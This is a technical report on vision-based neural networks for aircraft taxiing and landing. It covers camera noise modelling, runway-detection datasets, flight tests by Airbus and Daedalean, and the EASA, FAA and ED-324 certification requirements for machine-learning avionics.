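Sensor noise is the easiest omission to repair because engineers can measure it on the ground. They point the camera at an evenly lit surface and take two pictures at each of several brightness levels. Subtracting one picture from the other removes the fixed pattern and leaves the noise that changes from frame to frame. Half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of a single picture. In the camera's own grey levels, the earlier formula σ² = N + r² becomes

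variance = K × (mean brightness) + K²r²

where K is the number of grey levels per electron, r is the read noise in electrons, and brightness is measured above the level of a completely dark picture. Suppose the variance is 54 at a brightness of 100 and 504 at a brightness of 1,000. The slope gives K = 450/900 = 0.5. The remaining variance of 4 equals K²r², so the read noise is 4 electrons.

Flight recordings can then show whether the noise stays the same when the camera is hot and the engine is running. Subtracting one frame from the next doesn't isolate the noise in flight, because the scene moves between frames. But a patch of clear sky is nearly uniform, so the differences between neighbouring pixels there give a usable estimate of the noise once the fixed pattern is removed.

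To add this noise to a rendered image, software works through the camera's steps in order:

1. Undo the brightness adjustment that makes the image look right on a screen.
2. Convert each pixel's brightness to an average number of electrons for the chosen exposure.
3. Draw a random count with that average, then add read noise and the same fixed pattern in every frame.
4. Convert back to grey levels, round, and cut off values beyond black and white.
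5. Apply the real camera's own processing, such as sharpening or compression, and only then shrink the image for the network.

A common shortcut is to add the same amount of Gaussian noise to every pixel of the finished picture, but a real camera's noise varies with brightness. With a read noise of 4 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons from a painted line has a noise of about 100 electrons, while one that collects 400 from shaded tarmac has a noise of about 20. A single noise level can therefore be five times too strong for the tarmac or five times too weak for the paint.

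In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues describe a rendering system that can add sensor noise, colour fringes and darkened corners to match a given camera. They developed the renderer at the Swiss company Daedalean and tested the company's landing system with the FAA.

A model fitted to pixels represents only the camera's effects. Engineers can instead fit a model to the network's errors, which they measure in flight by comparing its position estimates with a more accurate source. That model includes how long the errors last and the effects of glare, worn paint and anything else the aircraft encountered, but it applies only to conditions like those of the flights.

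### Runway detectors and five sources of images

Images of the same runway differ from one simulator to another, and a detector trained on one source may do badly on another. *LARD 2.0* tests this with about 110,000 images from five sources, covering 260 of the world's busiest airports. Three of the sources, Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, are virtual globes, which lay satellite photographs over a model of the ground. The other two, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, are flight simulators.

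Its operational design domain covers approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the start of the runway, up to 3 degrees to either side, on descent paths between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The weather is always good, and the runway must have the striped markings that pilots call piano keys. Training images came from half the airports and test images from the other half, so every test runway was new to the detector.

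A detector trained on runways inside this domain reached an average precision of 0.967. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of runways the detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. A detection is right if its box has an overlap score, described earlier, of at least 0.5. Raising the required overlap to 0.75 lowered the average precision to 0.812.

The same detector found only 57% of the 8,178 runways just outside the domain. Adding such runways to the training set raised that share to 95% but lowered the precision inside the domain from 0.967 to 0.870, mainly because detections of runways outside the domain count as false alarms.

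To compare the sources, the researchers trained eleven more detectors: one on each source, one on each set of four, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources, probably because it had learned how X-Plane draws runways. A detector trained on either Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both use flat satellite photographs, did fairly well on the other. Google Earth Studio, which combines photographs with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source.

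The X-Plane result weakens the evidence on taxiing, because the networks in most of those studies were trained and tested in X-Plane. A network that is accurate in X-Plane can fail on images from any other source, including a real camera.

All these scores come from synthetic images. Performance on real ones could be worse, because the researchers discarded about a quarter of the planned images, including some with badly worn or missing markings, which real runways sometimes have. Many of the other discarded images had rendering faults that no camera would produce. The test is harsher than real flying in one respect, because it draws the aircraft's attitude evenly from the permitted range. Far from the runway, this makes a bank of 25 degrees as common as level flight.

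The first version, *LARD* (2023), included a test in which a detector trained on synthetic images of certain runways had to find the same runways in real video from commercial aircraft. Because the runways were the same, the test isolated the effect of moving from rendered to real images. Acubed also tested a network on real images after training it only on synthetic ones. The network estimated the distance to the runway to within a few per cent on synthetic images and did "surprisingly well" on real ones, but Acubed gave no figures for the real images. At first the team had only a few real landings at Toulouse, with boxes drawn around the runway in some of the images and no record of the true distance. It later calculated the distances from the aircraft's position measurements.

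### Airbus's flights

Airbus has gone furthest in letting a camera system control a large aircraft. Its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) ran from 2018 to 2020 and used an A350-1000 airliner (AIN, *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project*, 2020). The first automatic take-off used image recognition on the aircraft instead of radio signals from an instrument landing system (Airbus, 2020). Airbus had made more than 500 test flights by the end of the project (Airbus, 2020). About 450 gathered video for developing the software, and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each.

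Those 30 landings show that cameras can guide an airliner to the ground in a closed loop, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Airbus published no position errors, weather conditions or number of times the crew had to step in. It lists Acubed's Wayfinder team among the developers but doesn't identify the network that guided the landings. Even 30 faultless landings would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in those conditions was below about 10%.

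Vision-based landing was still in research in 2026. Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes a Vision Landing Application that analyses runway features in real time and is "far from commercial certification". It is meant to give pilots or the aircraft an additional, independent source of position. IMV Europe's *Airbus's edge AI vision could land jets without assistance, says R&D leader* lists bad weather, late alignment with the runway and airfields without landing equipment among the remaining difficulties.

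### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean's tests with the FAA, by contrast, produced detailed error figures, but a human pilot flew the aircraft throughout. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights on Florida's Atlantic coast. The summary lists 18 approaches, but the charts cover 20. One network found the runway, a second measured its shape in the image, and conventional software calculated the aircraft's position and smoothed it over time. A screen displayed the resulting guidance. Satellite navigation helped select the runway at the start and later served as the reference for measuring errors.

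The first flight took place around midday in clear weather with scattered clouds. On its first approach, to a runway the network had trained on, the system locked on 3.5 km out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite track most of the way. The test could not have shown much better accuracy, because the satellite position was itself uncertain by about 10 m, which is 0.3 degrees as seen from 1.9 km.

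The second flight began shortly before sunset, with the sun in view and severe glare. The system still gave useful guidance on most approaches, but it found the runway later as the light faded and did not find it at all on the final landing. The FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and could expose for at most 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the pilots' view. A simulator that matched the brightness to human eyesight would not have reproduced this problem.

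The flights exposed several other faults:

- On two approaches to an unfamiliar airport, a parallel runway came into view first. The system failed to lock on to the right one, recognised its own high uncertainty and gave no guidance.
- On two approaches in the evening, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The monitor meant to catch unfamiliar images was not finished and was switched off. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version recognises this case easily.
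- While cruising between airports, the system briefly took a river with two bridges for a runway.
- The onboard computer could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, so the system lost track of it during sharp turns.
- The database held slightly wrong runway widths, which made the calculated distance and height wrong. If it gives 30 m for a runway that is really 32 m wide, every distance comes out 6% too short, or 125 m at 2 km. The angles stay correct.

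Daedalean developed its network with about 200,000 real images and 30,000 synthetic ones, and used roughly 85% of them for training. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the network's errors on images they had held back, using a system that differed somewhat from the version flown in Florida. The table shows the vertical error in the runway's vanishing point, where its edges would meet in the image if extended to the horizon. The last column gives the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation the network predicted, which should be about 68%.

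| Images | Median error | 95% of errors below | Within predicted σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 pixels | 4.8 pixels | 88% |
| Real, from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
| Real, new approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.0 pixels | 15.9 pixels | 81% |
| Real, new approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 pixels | 52.8 pixels | 23% |
| Real, runways not used in training | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels | 23% |

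The median error was about three times as large on real images as on synthetic ones. Part of this difference may come from the labels, since people marked the runways in real images by hand and the synthetic labels are exact. Going from familiar to unfamiliar runways raised the error by a further factor of ten. Training on a wider variety of runways may therefore reduce such a network's error more than making the synthetic images more realistic. The network was also badly overconfident on the unfamiliar runways, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on the network's predicted uncertainty.

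Errors lasted about three seconds on average. A 90-second approach at six images a second gives 540 images but, because errors last this long, only about 30 independent measurements. If a taxiing network's errors lasted as long, a typical error of 1 m would move the aircraft about 0.45 m in the linear model, four times as far as independent errors would at the same image rate. Balduzzi and colleagues nevertheless treated errors as independent when they simulated whole approaches, and they excluded one runway with strongly biased errors from the calculation. They acknowledge both simplifications, which make the simulated guidance look better than it would be in flight.

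### Small aircraft and racing drones

Small aircraft allow closed-loop tests at little risk. *FalconWing* (2025) describes an ultra-light indoor aeroplane that made ten landing attempts using a vision-based controller. The researchers replayed all ten in a simulator from the same starting states. In the simulator, the aeroplane touched down an average of 0.37 m from the centreline with the vision-based controller and 0.15 m with a controller given the aeroplane's true state. Vision appeared to add about 0.22 m of error, but the researchers could not check this on the real aeroplane because they had no measurement of its true state.

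Testers can also create the disturbances physically, which avoids the question of whether simulated ones are realistic. In *Vision-based Quadrotor Landing Tests on a Large Stochastic Platform under Degraded Visibility*, Basak, Datta and Chopra (2026) landed a drone on a moving platform while they partly covered the platform's markings, dimmed the light, distorted the view with water and added glare. The drone landed in every scenario, with tracking errors of up to 14% of its size. Its vision algorithm may not be a neural network, but the same test would suit one.

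Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, is the clearest example of using flight errors to correct a simulator. In 2022, it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its developers trained the controller in simulation, then flew the drone on the real track while fixed cameras around the room recorded its true position. They fitted a statistical model to the differences between the true position and the drone's own estimate, added errors from that model to the simulator and trained the controller further. The correction required little flying, but it was specific to that drone and track.

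Verraest and colleagues' newer racing drone, whose network commands the motors directly, is easier to simulate because it reduces each camera image to a mask of the gates. The simulator only has to reproduce the shape of the gates, not the lighting or texture, but the network that draws the mask still has to handle both.

### Which conclusions carry over?

A weakness found in a simulator carries over to a real aircraft if its cause also exists outside the simulator. The aircraft's own shadow, a crossing runway and a misleading side marking all made taxiing networks fail in X-Plane, and all three would also appear in a real camera's images. The parallel runway and the river in Florida were real objects that misled a network in much the same way as the side marking. But some simulated failures may come from the rendering itself. Engineers can often check this without flying by photographing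 the same place from a parked aircraft at the same time of day and running the network on the pictures.

Finding no failures in a simulator is much weaker evidence, since the simulator may lack the cause of a failure. Comparisons between designs partly carry over to real flight. In the indoor flights by Polevoy and colleagues, the best of the three systems in simulation was also the best in reality, but the other two did far worse than in simulation.

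Local robustness proofs depend only on the network and the starting image, so they hold for any camera image within δ of that starting image. A real image will rarely be that close to a rendered one, so proofs meant for a real aircraft should start from real images, as the Airbus study of runway objects did.

Failure rates need calibration because they are very sensitive to the size of the errors. Suppose errors are Gaussian and guidance fails when an error exceeds three times the standard deviation measured in the simulator. In the simulator, this happens in 0.27% of cases. Now suppose real errors are 3.2 times as large, which is the ratio of the real and synthetic medians in the first two rows of Daedalean's results. The limit is then less than one standard deviation of the real errors, and 35% of them exceed it, about 130 times the simulated rate.

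To calibrate a rate from the simulator, a developer can fly a varied set of approaches, render the same approaches in the simulator and compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images. The comparison has to cover the average error, the spread and how long errors last. The developer then adjusts the simulator and checks it against flights not used in the adjustment. If all the flights took place on clear days, the corrected rate applies only to clear days.

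## What must a developer show an aviation regulator?

A developer who seeks approval for an aircraft system has to show that its failures are rare enough for the harm they could do, a principle EASA states in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The likelihood of failure is hard to establish for a network that steers from camera images, and the standards for ordinary aircraft software help only partly.

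### Severity, failure rates and assurance levels

Regulators sort failures into classes by their effect. Each class has a permitted rate and a development assurance level (DAL), which determines how thoroughly the developer must plan, check and document the work. The usual figures for large aeroplanes are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
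|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

Small aeroplanes have looser limits, and the figure for minor failures is only a guide.

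The level depends on the network's job. If a camera system shows guidance to a pilot who can see the runway, an error is probably minor. If the same network lands an airliner in fog with no other source of position data, an error could be catastrophic. The runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied for the FAA works only after touchdown, but it is still at level A because an airliner that leaves the runway at high speed can kill people.

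### What testing alone can show

The last column of the table assumes that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs that chance to be at most 5%, so

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails no more than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of flight without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to reach that total. One failure during the test raises it to 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

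Counting landings instead of hours hardly reduces the testing needed. If flights last two hours on average, the limit allows one catastrophic landing failure in 500 million flights, and the developer needs 1.5 billion landings without one. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so that many landings would take nearly 40 years of the world's airline traffic.

Simulation is faster. Ten thousand simulated aircraft running continuously would accumulate 3 billion hours in about 34 years, and importance sampling could greatly shorten this. But those hours are useful evidence only if the simulated aircraft fail as often as real ones would, and the X-Plane and flight-test results give little reason to assume they do.

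A determined developer could support a level C claim mainly by testing, since a hundred aircraft could fly 300,000 hours in a year. At levels A and B, the evidence has to include more than testing.

### Why the standard for ordinary software does not fit

Aviation safety assessments give electronic hardware a failure rate, because parts fail at random, but they normally give software none. As EASA explains, they rely on a disciplined development method to keep the risk of a harmful software error low enough. Developers don't test even ordinary aviation software to one failure in a billion hours.

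For airborne software, the developer follows DO-178C. The developer writes down each requirement, traces it to the code that implements it, and traces the code back so that every line serves a requirement. Tests based on the requirements must then exercise the code, more exhaustively when a failure would be more serious. For example, a program may be required to raise an alarm when the aircraft is more than 7 m from the centreline. One comparison in the code implements this requirement, and two tests, at 6 m and 8 m, cover both outcomes.

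In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why a trained network does not fit this scheme. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would like a workable route to approval. No requirement states what any one of the network's constants should be, and nobody can infer a requirement from the constants. Code coverage also loses its meaning, because a network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run for every image. A single test image can therefore execute all of the code, even if the network mistakes a side marking for the centreline.

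Developers train the network on powerful computers, but the finished network runs on a small computer in the aircraft that may round numbers differently. Following DO-178C can help show that the flight computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but it can't show that training produced the right constants.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA asks developers for learning assurance, the planned evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained system must perform as specified and show "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Engineers draw ordinary development as a V that runs from requirements down to detailed design and back up through testing. EASA draws the learning assurance process as a W, made of two Vs side by side. The first covers the data, the training and the tests of the trained network, and the second covers the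 network's conversion for the flight computer and further tests.

Issue 02 applies to systems that assist a person (Level 1) or act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). It deals mainly with networks trained on labelled examples, including the taxiing and landing networks. EASA will at first accept such networks only at levels C and D, because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at A and B do not exist yet. It also rules out networks that keep learning in operation.

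The most detailed requirements concern the data and the conditions of use, and noise tests bear on nearly all of them.

The developer must define the operational design domain, which sets the parameters of the conditions in which the network has to work. EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and the "level of blur coming from vibrations at the level of a camera", so the domain should cover the camera's electronics as well as the weather. For a taxiing camera, the developer might state that a mid-grey pixel collects between 100 and 10,000 electrons, so that noise ranges from 11% down to 1% of the signal, and that blur never exceeds two pixels. "Daylight" would be too vague, because the same dusk scene can be clean or noisy depending on the lens and exposure.

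Developers must still decide partly for themselves how to write such a definition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format because EASA provides no further guidance on the concept.

**Data coverage.** "The data sets should be reviewed to evaluate their completeness" against the operational design domain. One method that EASA describes divides the domain into boxes and counts the examples in each. Five light levels, three levels of blur, four kinds of weather, eight crosstrack intervals and six heading intervals would make 2,880 boxes, which would take 288,000 images to fill at 100 per box. Another parameter with five values would multiply both totals by five. The count can also overstate coverage, since consecutive frames that fill a box all share the same weather.

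EASA funded research on such methods through MLEAP, a two-year project on approving machine learning. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The project looked for concrete ways to show generalisation, data coverage and the robustness of algorithms and models. According to EASA's Issue 02, it found that developers have to assess the completeness of data case by case with several tools, and that this work usually depends heavily on expert judgement.

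One of those tools, principal component analysis, reduces each image to a point on a two-dimensional plot, where empty areas suggest missing data. It would be a poor check for sensor noise, because independent noise spreads evenly over all the dimensions of an image. With 128 pixels, the plot captures less than 2% of that noise, so a data set with no noise would look almost the same as one with a lot. The developer has to record the exposure and gain for every image and count those values instead.

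**Stability.** Before training, the developer must set "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels". For stability, "the level of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD" (operational design domain). This wording favours noise as strong as the real camera produces. The proof that Boeing's runway-point network withstands noise of 0.00000001 would count for little, because every camera produces more noise than that. Developers could still use worst-case patterns, but they would have to argue that the domain contains something similar.

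A practical test would add measured camera noise to each test image a hundred times and record the average shift in the position estimate and the scatter around it. The shift and the scatter need different limits because a lasting shift moves the aircraft far more than independent scatter of the same size. In the taxiing model, a developer could tolerate 1 m of scatter but only a few tenths of a metre of shift.

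**Uncertainty from the sensor.** EASA distinguishes randomness in the data, such as that caused by sensor noise, from gaps in what the network has learned. More training data can fill the gaps, but some randomness always remains. The developer must reduce this randomness as far as is practical and assess its effects "at system level". For a steering network, this suggests testing closed-loop runs with noise as well as measuring accuracy on single images.

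When a network is trained only on noiseless X-Plane images, its first failures in dim light come from the lack of noise in its training data. The remaining error can be attributed to the camera only after the network has been trained on realistic noise.

Sensor faults can push images outside the declared domain, and EASA expects developers to detect this and keep the aircraft safe. Noise tests should therefore continue past the domain's limits. If the domain ends at 100 electrons per pixel, a tester could go down to 50, where noise reaches 17% of the signal, and check that the monitor raises an alarm before the steering becomes dangerous.

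For all these tests, EASA would prefer test data from real recordings, with synthetic images only as a complement. A noise study done entirely in X-Plane would be a weak basis for approval.

### Why a guarantee on new images is so hard to give

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may do in operation than in development. One of the classical bounds that EASA quotes is

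gap < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N )

where N is the number of training images, d measures the complexity of the type of network and p is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Take a small network with d = 2,000 and p = 0.001. With 10,000 training images the gap is 0.68, so a network that is wrong on 2% of its training images could be wrong on 70% in operation. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 250 million images. A network a thousand times as complex needs 250 billion.

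EASA acknowledges that bounds based on a network's complexity are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It allows bounds based on test images instead, which don't depend on complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a network is tested on n independent images, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its test error rate by more than √(ln(1/p) / (2n)) is at most p. For a gap of 0.01 and p = 0.001, 35,000 images are enough.

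The failure rate matters for a neural network in a way that it doesn't for ordinary software. Where a safety assessment requires numbers, EASA wants the network's measured performance to supply a conservative estimate of how often it will fail. An uncertainty of one image in 100 is achievable, but it is crude compared with a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. To meet that rate, the developer has to show that single bad images rarely lead to a failure, which depends on how long the errors last.

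### Where the European rules stand

The concept papers are non-binding guidance. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025, according to EASA's summary for an aviation conference (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

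*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. A developer of a taxiing system therefore has a fair idea of what EASA will want, but no final rule to comply with.

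EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and Level 3 (advanced automation), where the person responsible may be remote or absent. Several of the drone controllers described earlier were trained with reinforcement learning. An aircraft that taxis by camera fits Level 2 if a pilot can override it at any moment, but would be Level 3 without a pilot.

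*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes credit for a "net safety benefit", which could matter for vision systems. If a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This might bring a level B function down to level C, within reach of today's methods. The case for such credit is strongest where the alternative is worse, for example when a pilot is incapacitated.

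A developer could also use shadow operation, in which the system runs on real flights without controlling the aircraft. A hundred aircraft could record 300,000 hours a year this way and encounter far more weather, markings and camera faults than any test programme. But the network's errors never move the aircraft, so the developer still needs a closed-loop simulation to determine how they would affect its path.

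### The joint standard and the FAA

European and US regulators both accept DO-178C, so a developer can meet one software standard for both. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in autumn 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion document with use cases and another on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

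The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B, so a developer of an automatic landing system can't rely on the standard for the hardest part of the approval.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps existing rules wherever they work and settles new questions product by product, in documents called issue papers. It wants to start with low-criticality applications and extend the methods as it gains experience. Like EASA, it starts with networks that stop learning before they enter service.

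The two regulators put the weight of evidence in different places. EASA's objectives follow the whole development process. The FAA has objected that ED-324 pays too much attention to that process and too little to the finished network. It has described to industry a set of properties that a developer should turn into requirements and then demonstrate. They include:

- the expected error in operation, and the statistical confidence in it
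- sensitivity, which is the change in the output when the input changes slightly
- data completeness over the range of valid inputs

Of these, sensitivity bears most directly on noise. It is close to local robustness, so a developer could provide the evidence with a verifier for small networks and a noise test for large ones. The FAA's emphasis is sound, because two networks trained by the same process can respond differently to a disturbed image, and the difference shows up only in tests on the finished network. The same measurements would serve both regulators, but the regulators differ in how much documentation of the data and training they require alongside them. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise developers to prepare for the stricter demand on each point.

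### What regulators have approved

Regulators have already approved automatic landing, but that is little help to a developer seeking approval for a vision system. The FAA and EASA certified the Safety Autoland function of the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). If the pilot is incapacitated, the function uses weather, aircraft status and navigation data to select an airport, then lands the aircraft and shuts down the engine. It is part of a Garmin flight deck, and Garmin's earlier Autoland systems use no camera. They follow a satellite-guided approach and measure height above the runway with a radar altimeter. If the Pilatus version works the same way, its approval does not show that regulators will accept a neural network finding the runway.

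The clearest agreement with a regulator on a neural network concerns a task much less critical than steering. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a compact network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins submitted information on the network's design and operational design domain, the origin of its training data, the training procedure, and test results against its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. It did not relax any requirements for the network, even though the network is only part of a larger system.

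This is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it doesn't address the problems of cameras. Shadows and worn paint don't affect a network that recommends an altitude, and a pilot can still reject a wrong recommendation.

In Europe, EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Issue 02 includes Boeing's taxiing system and Daedalean's landing guidance as worked examples, but that is well short of approval. In 2026, Airbus called its own vision landing system far from certification. EASA's initial limit would also keep a vision network out of any role at level A or B.

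### Process, proof or a monitor?

Developers disagree about which kind of evidence should carry most of the weight at the higher levels.

Developers can argue from their development process because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion by testing, and aviation has long trusted software based on how people made it. A careful process also finds faults that tests of the finished network can miss. For example, checking the training data against a list of marking colours would have revealed the missing yellow lines in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues before anyone ran a test. The argument is weakest where it infers a low failure rate from a good process. Decades of service support that inference for ordinary software, but neural networks have no such record yet.

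A formal proof covers every input in a defined range, which neither process nor testing does. A supplement to DO-178C already allows proofs to replace some software tests in aviation. Proof suits a network like the altitude adviser, which has few inputs, all with a physical meaning, because an engineer can write down their whole range and a verifier can try to cover it. A camera network doesn't have such inputs. Proofs about the path of an aircraft it steers rely on a model that stands in for the camera, so a regulator who accepts the proof must also accept the model, and the evidence for the model is statistical. The verifier also needs scrutiny, because tools in the 2026 competition returned some wrong answers.

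The argument for a conventional monitor is that the regulator can rely less on the network. Suppose the network steers towards the runway's edge once in 10,000 hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the monitor and its backup may miss at most one in 100,000 of these errors. The developer can test this without waiting for the network to fail, by feeding in false position estimates. About 300,000 such trials without a miss would give 95% confidence in that limit, and 30,000 hours without a network failure would do the same for the network's assumed failure rate. Both numbers are realistic, and the monitor can be ordinary software that meets DO-178C.

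The calculation requires the monitor's misses to be independent of the cause of the network's failure, and the false estimates to resemble real ones. A monitor that uses the same image can't meet the first condition, but one that uses other sensors might. For taxiing, those sensors can be too inaccurate to replace the camera and still check it, because steering requires more accuracy than checking. A satellite receiver that is too inaccurate to keep the aircraft close to the centreline can usually still detect when the aircraft is about to cross the runway's edge.

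Under EASA's texts, the network could stay at assurance level C while a monitor outside the network's part of the system takes a higher level, if the safety assessment shows that the two are independent. The texts assign levels separately to the part that contains the network and to conventional parts, and they forbid lowering the level of items inside the network's part. A developer therefore couldn't place two networks there and justify a lower level for each by having them check each other.

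Of the three, the monitor has the most convincing route to approval for taxiing, where the aircraft can stop. The developer still needs a sound development process for the network, because a network that fails every few minutes would keep halting the aircraft. Landing is harder because the margins close to the ground shrink to a few metres, a go-around takes time, and many of the airports where a camera would be most useful have no instrument landing system to check it against. If satellite signals are also missing or jammed, the aircraft has no independent source of position, so the network's own failures are classed as catastrophic and it must meet level A.
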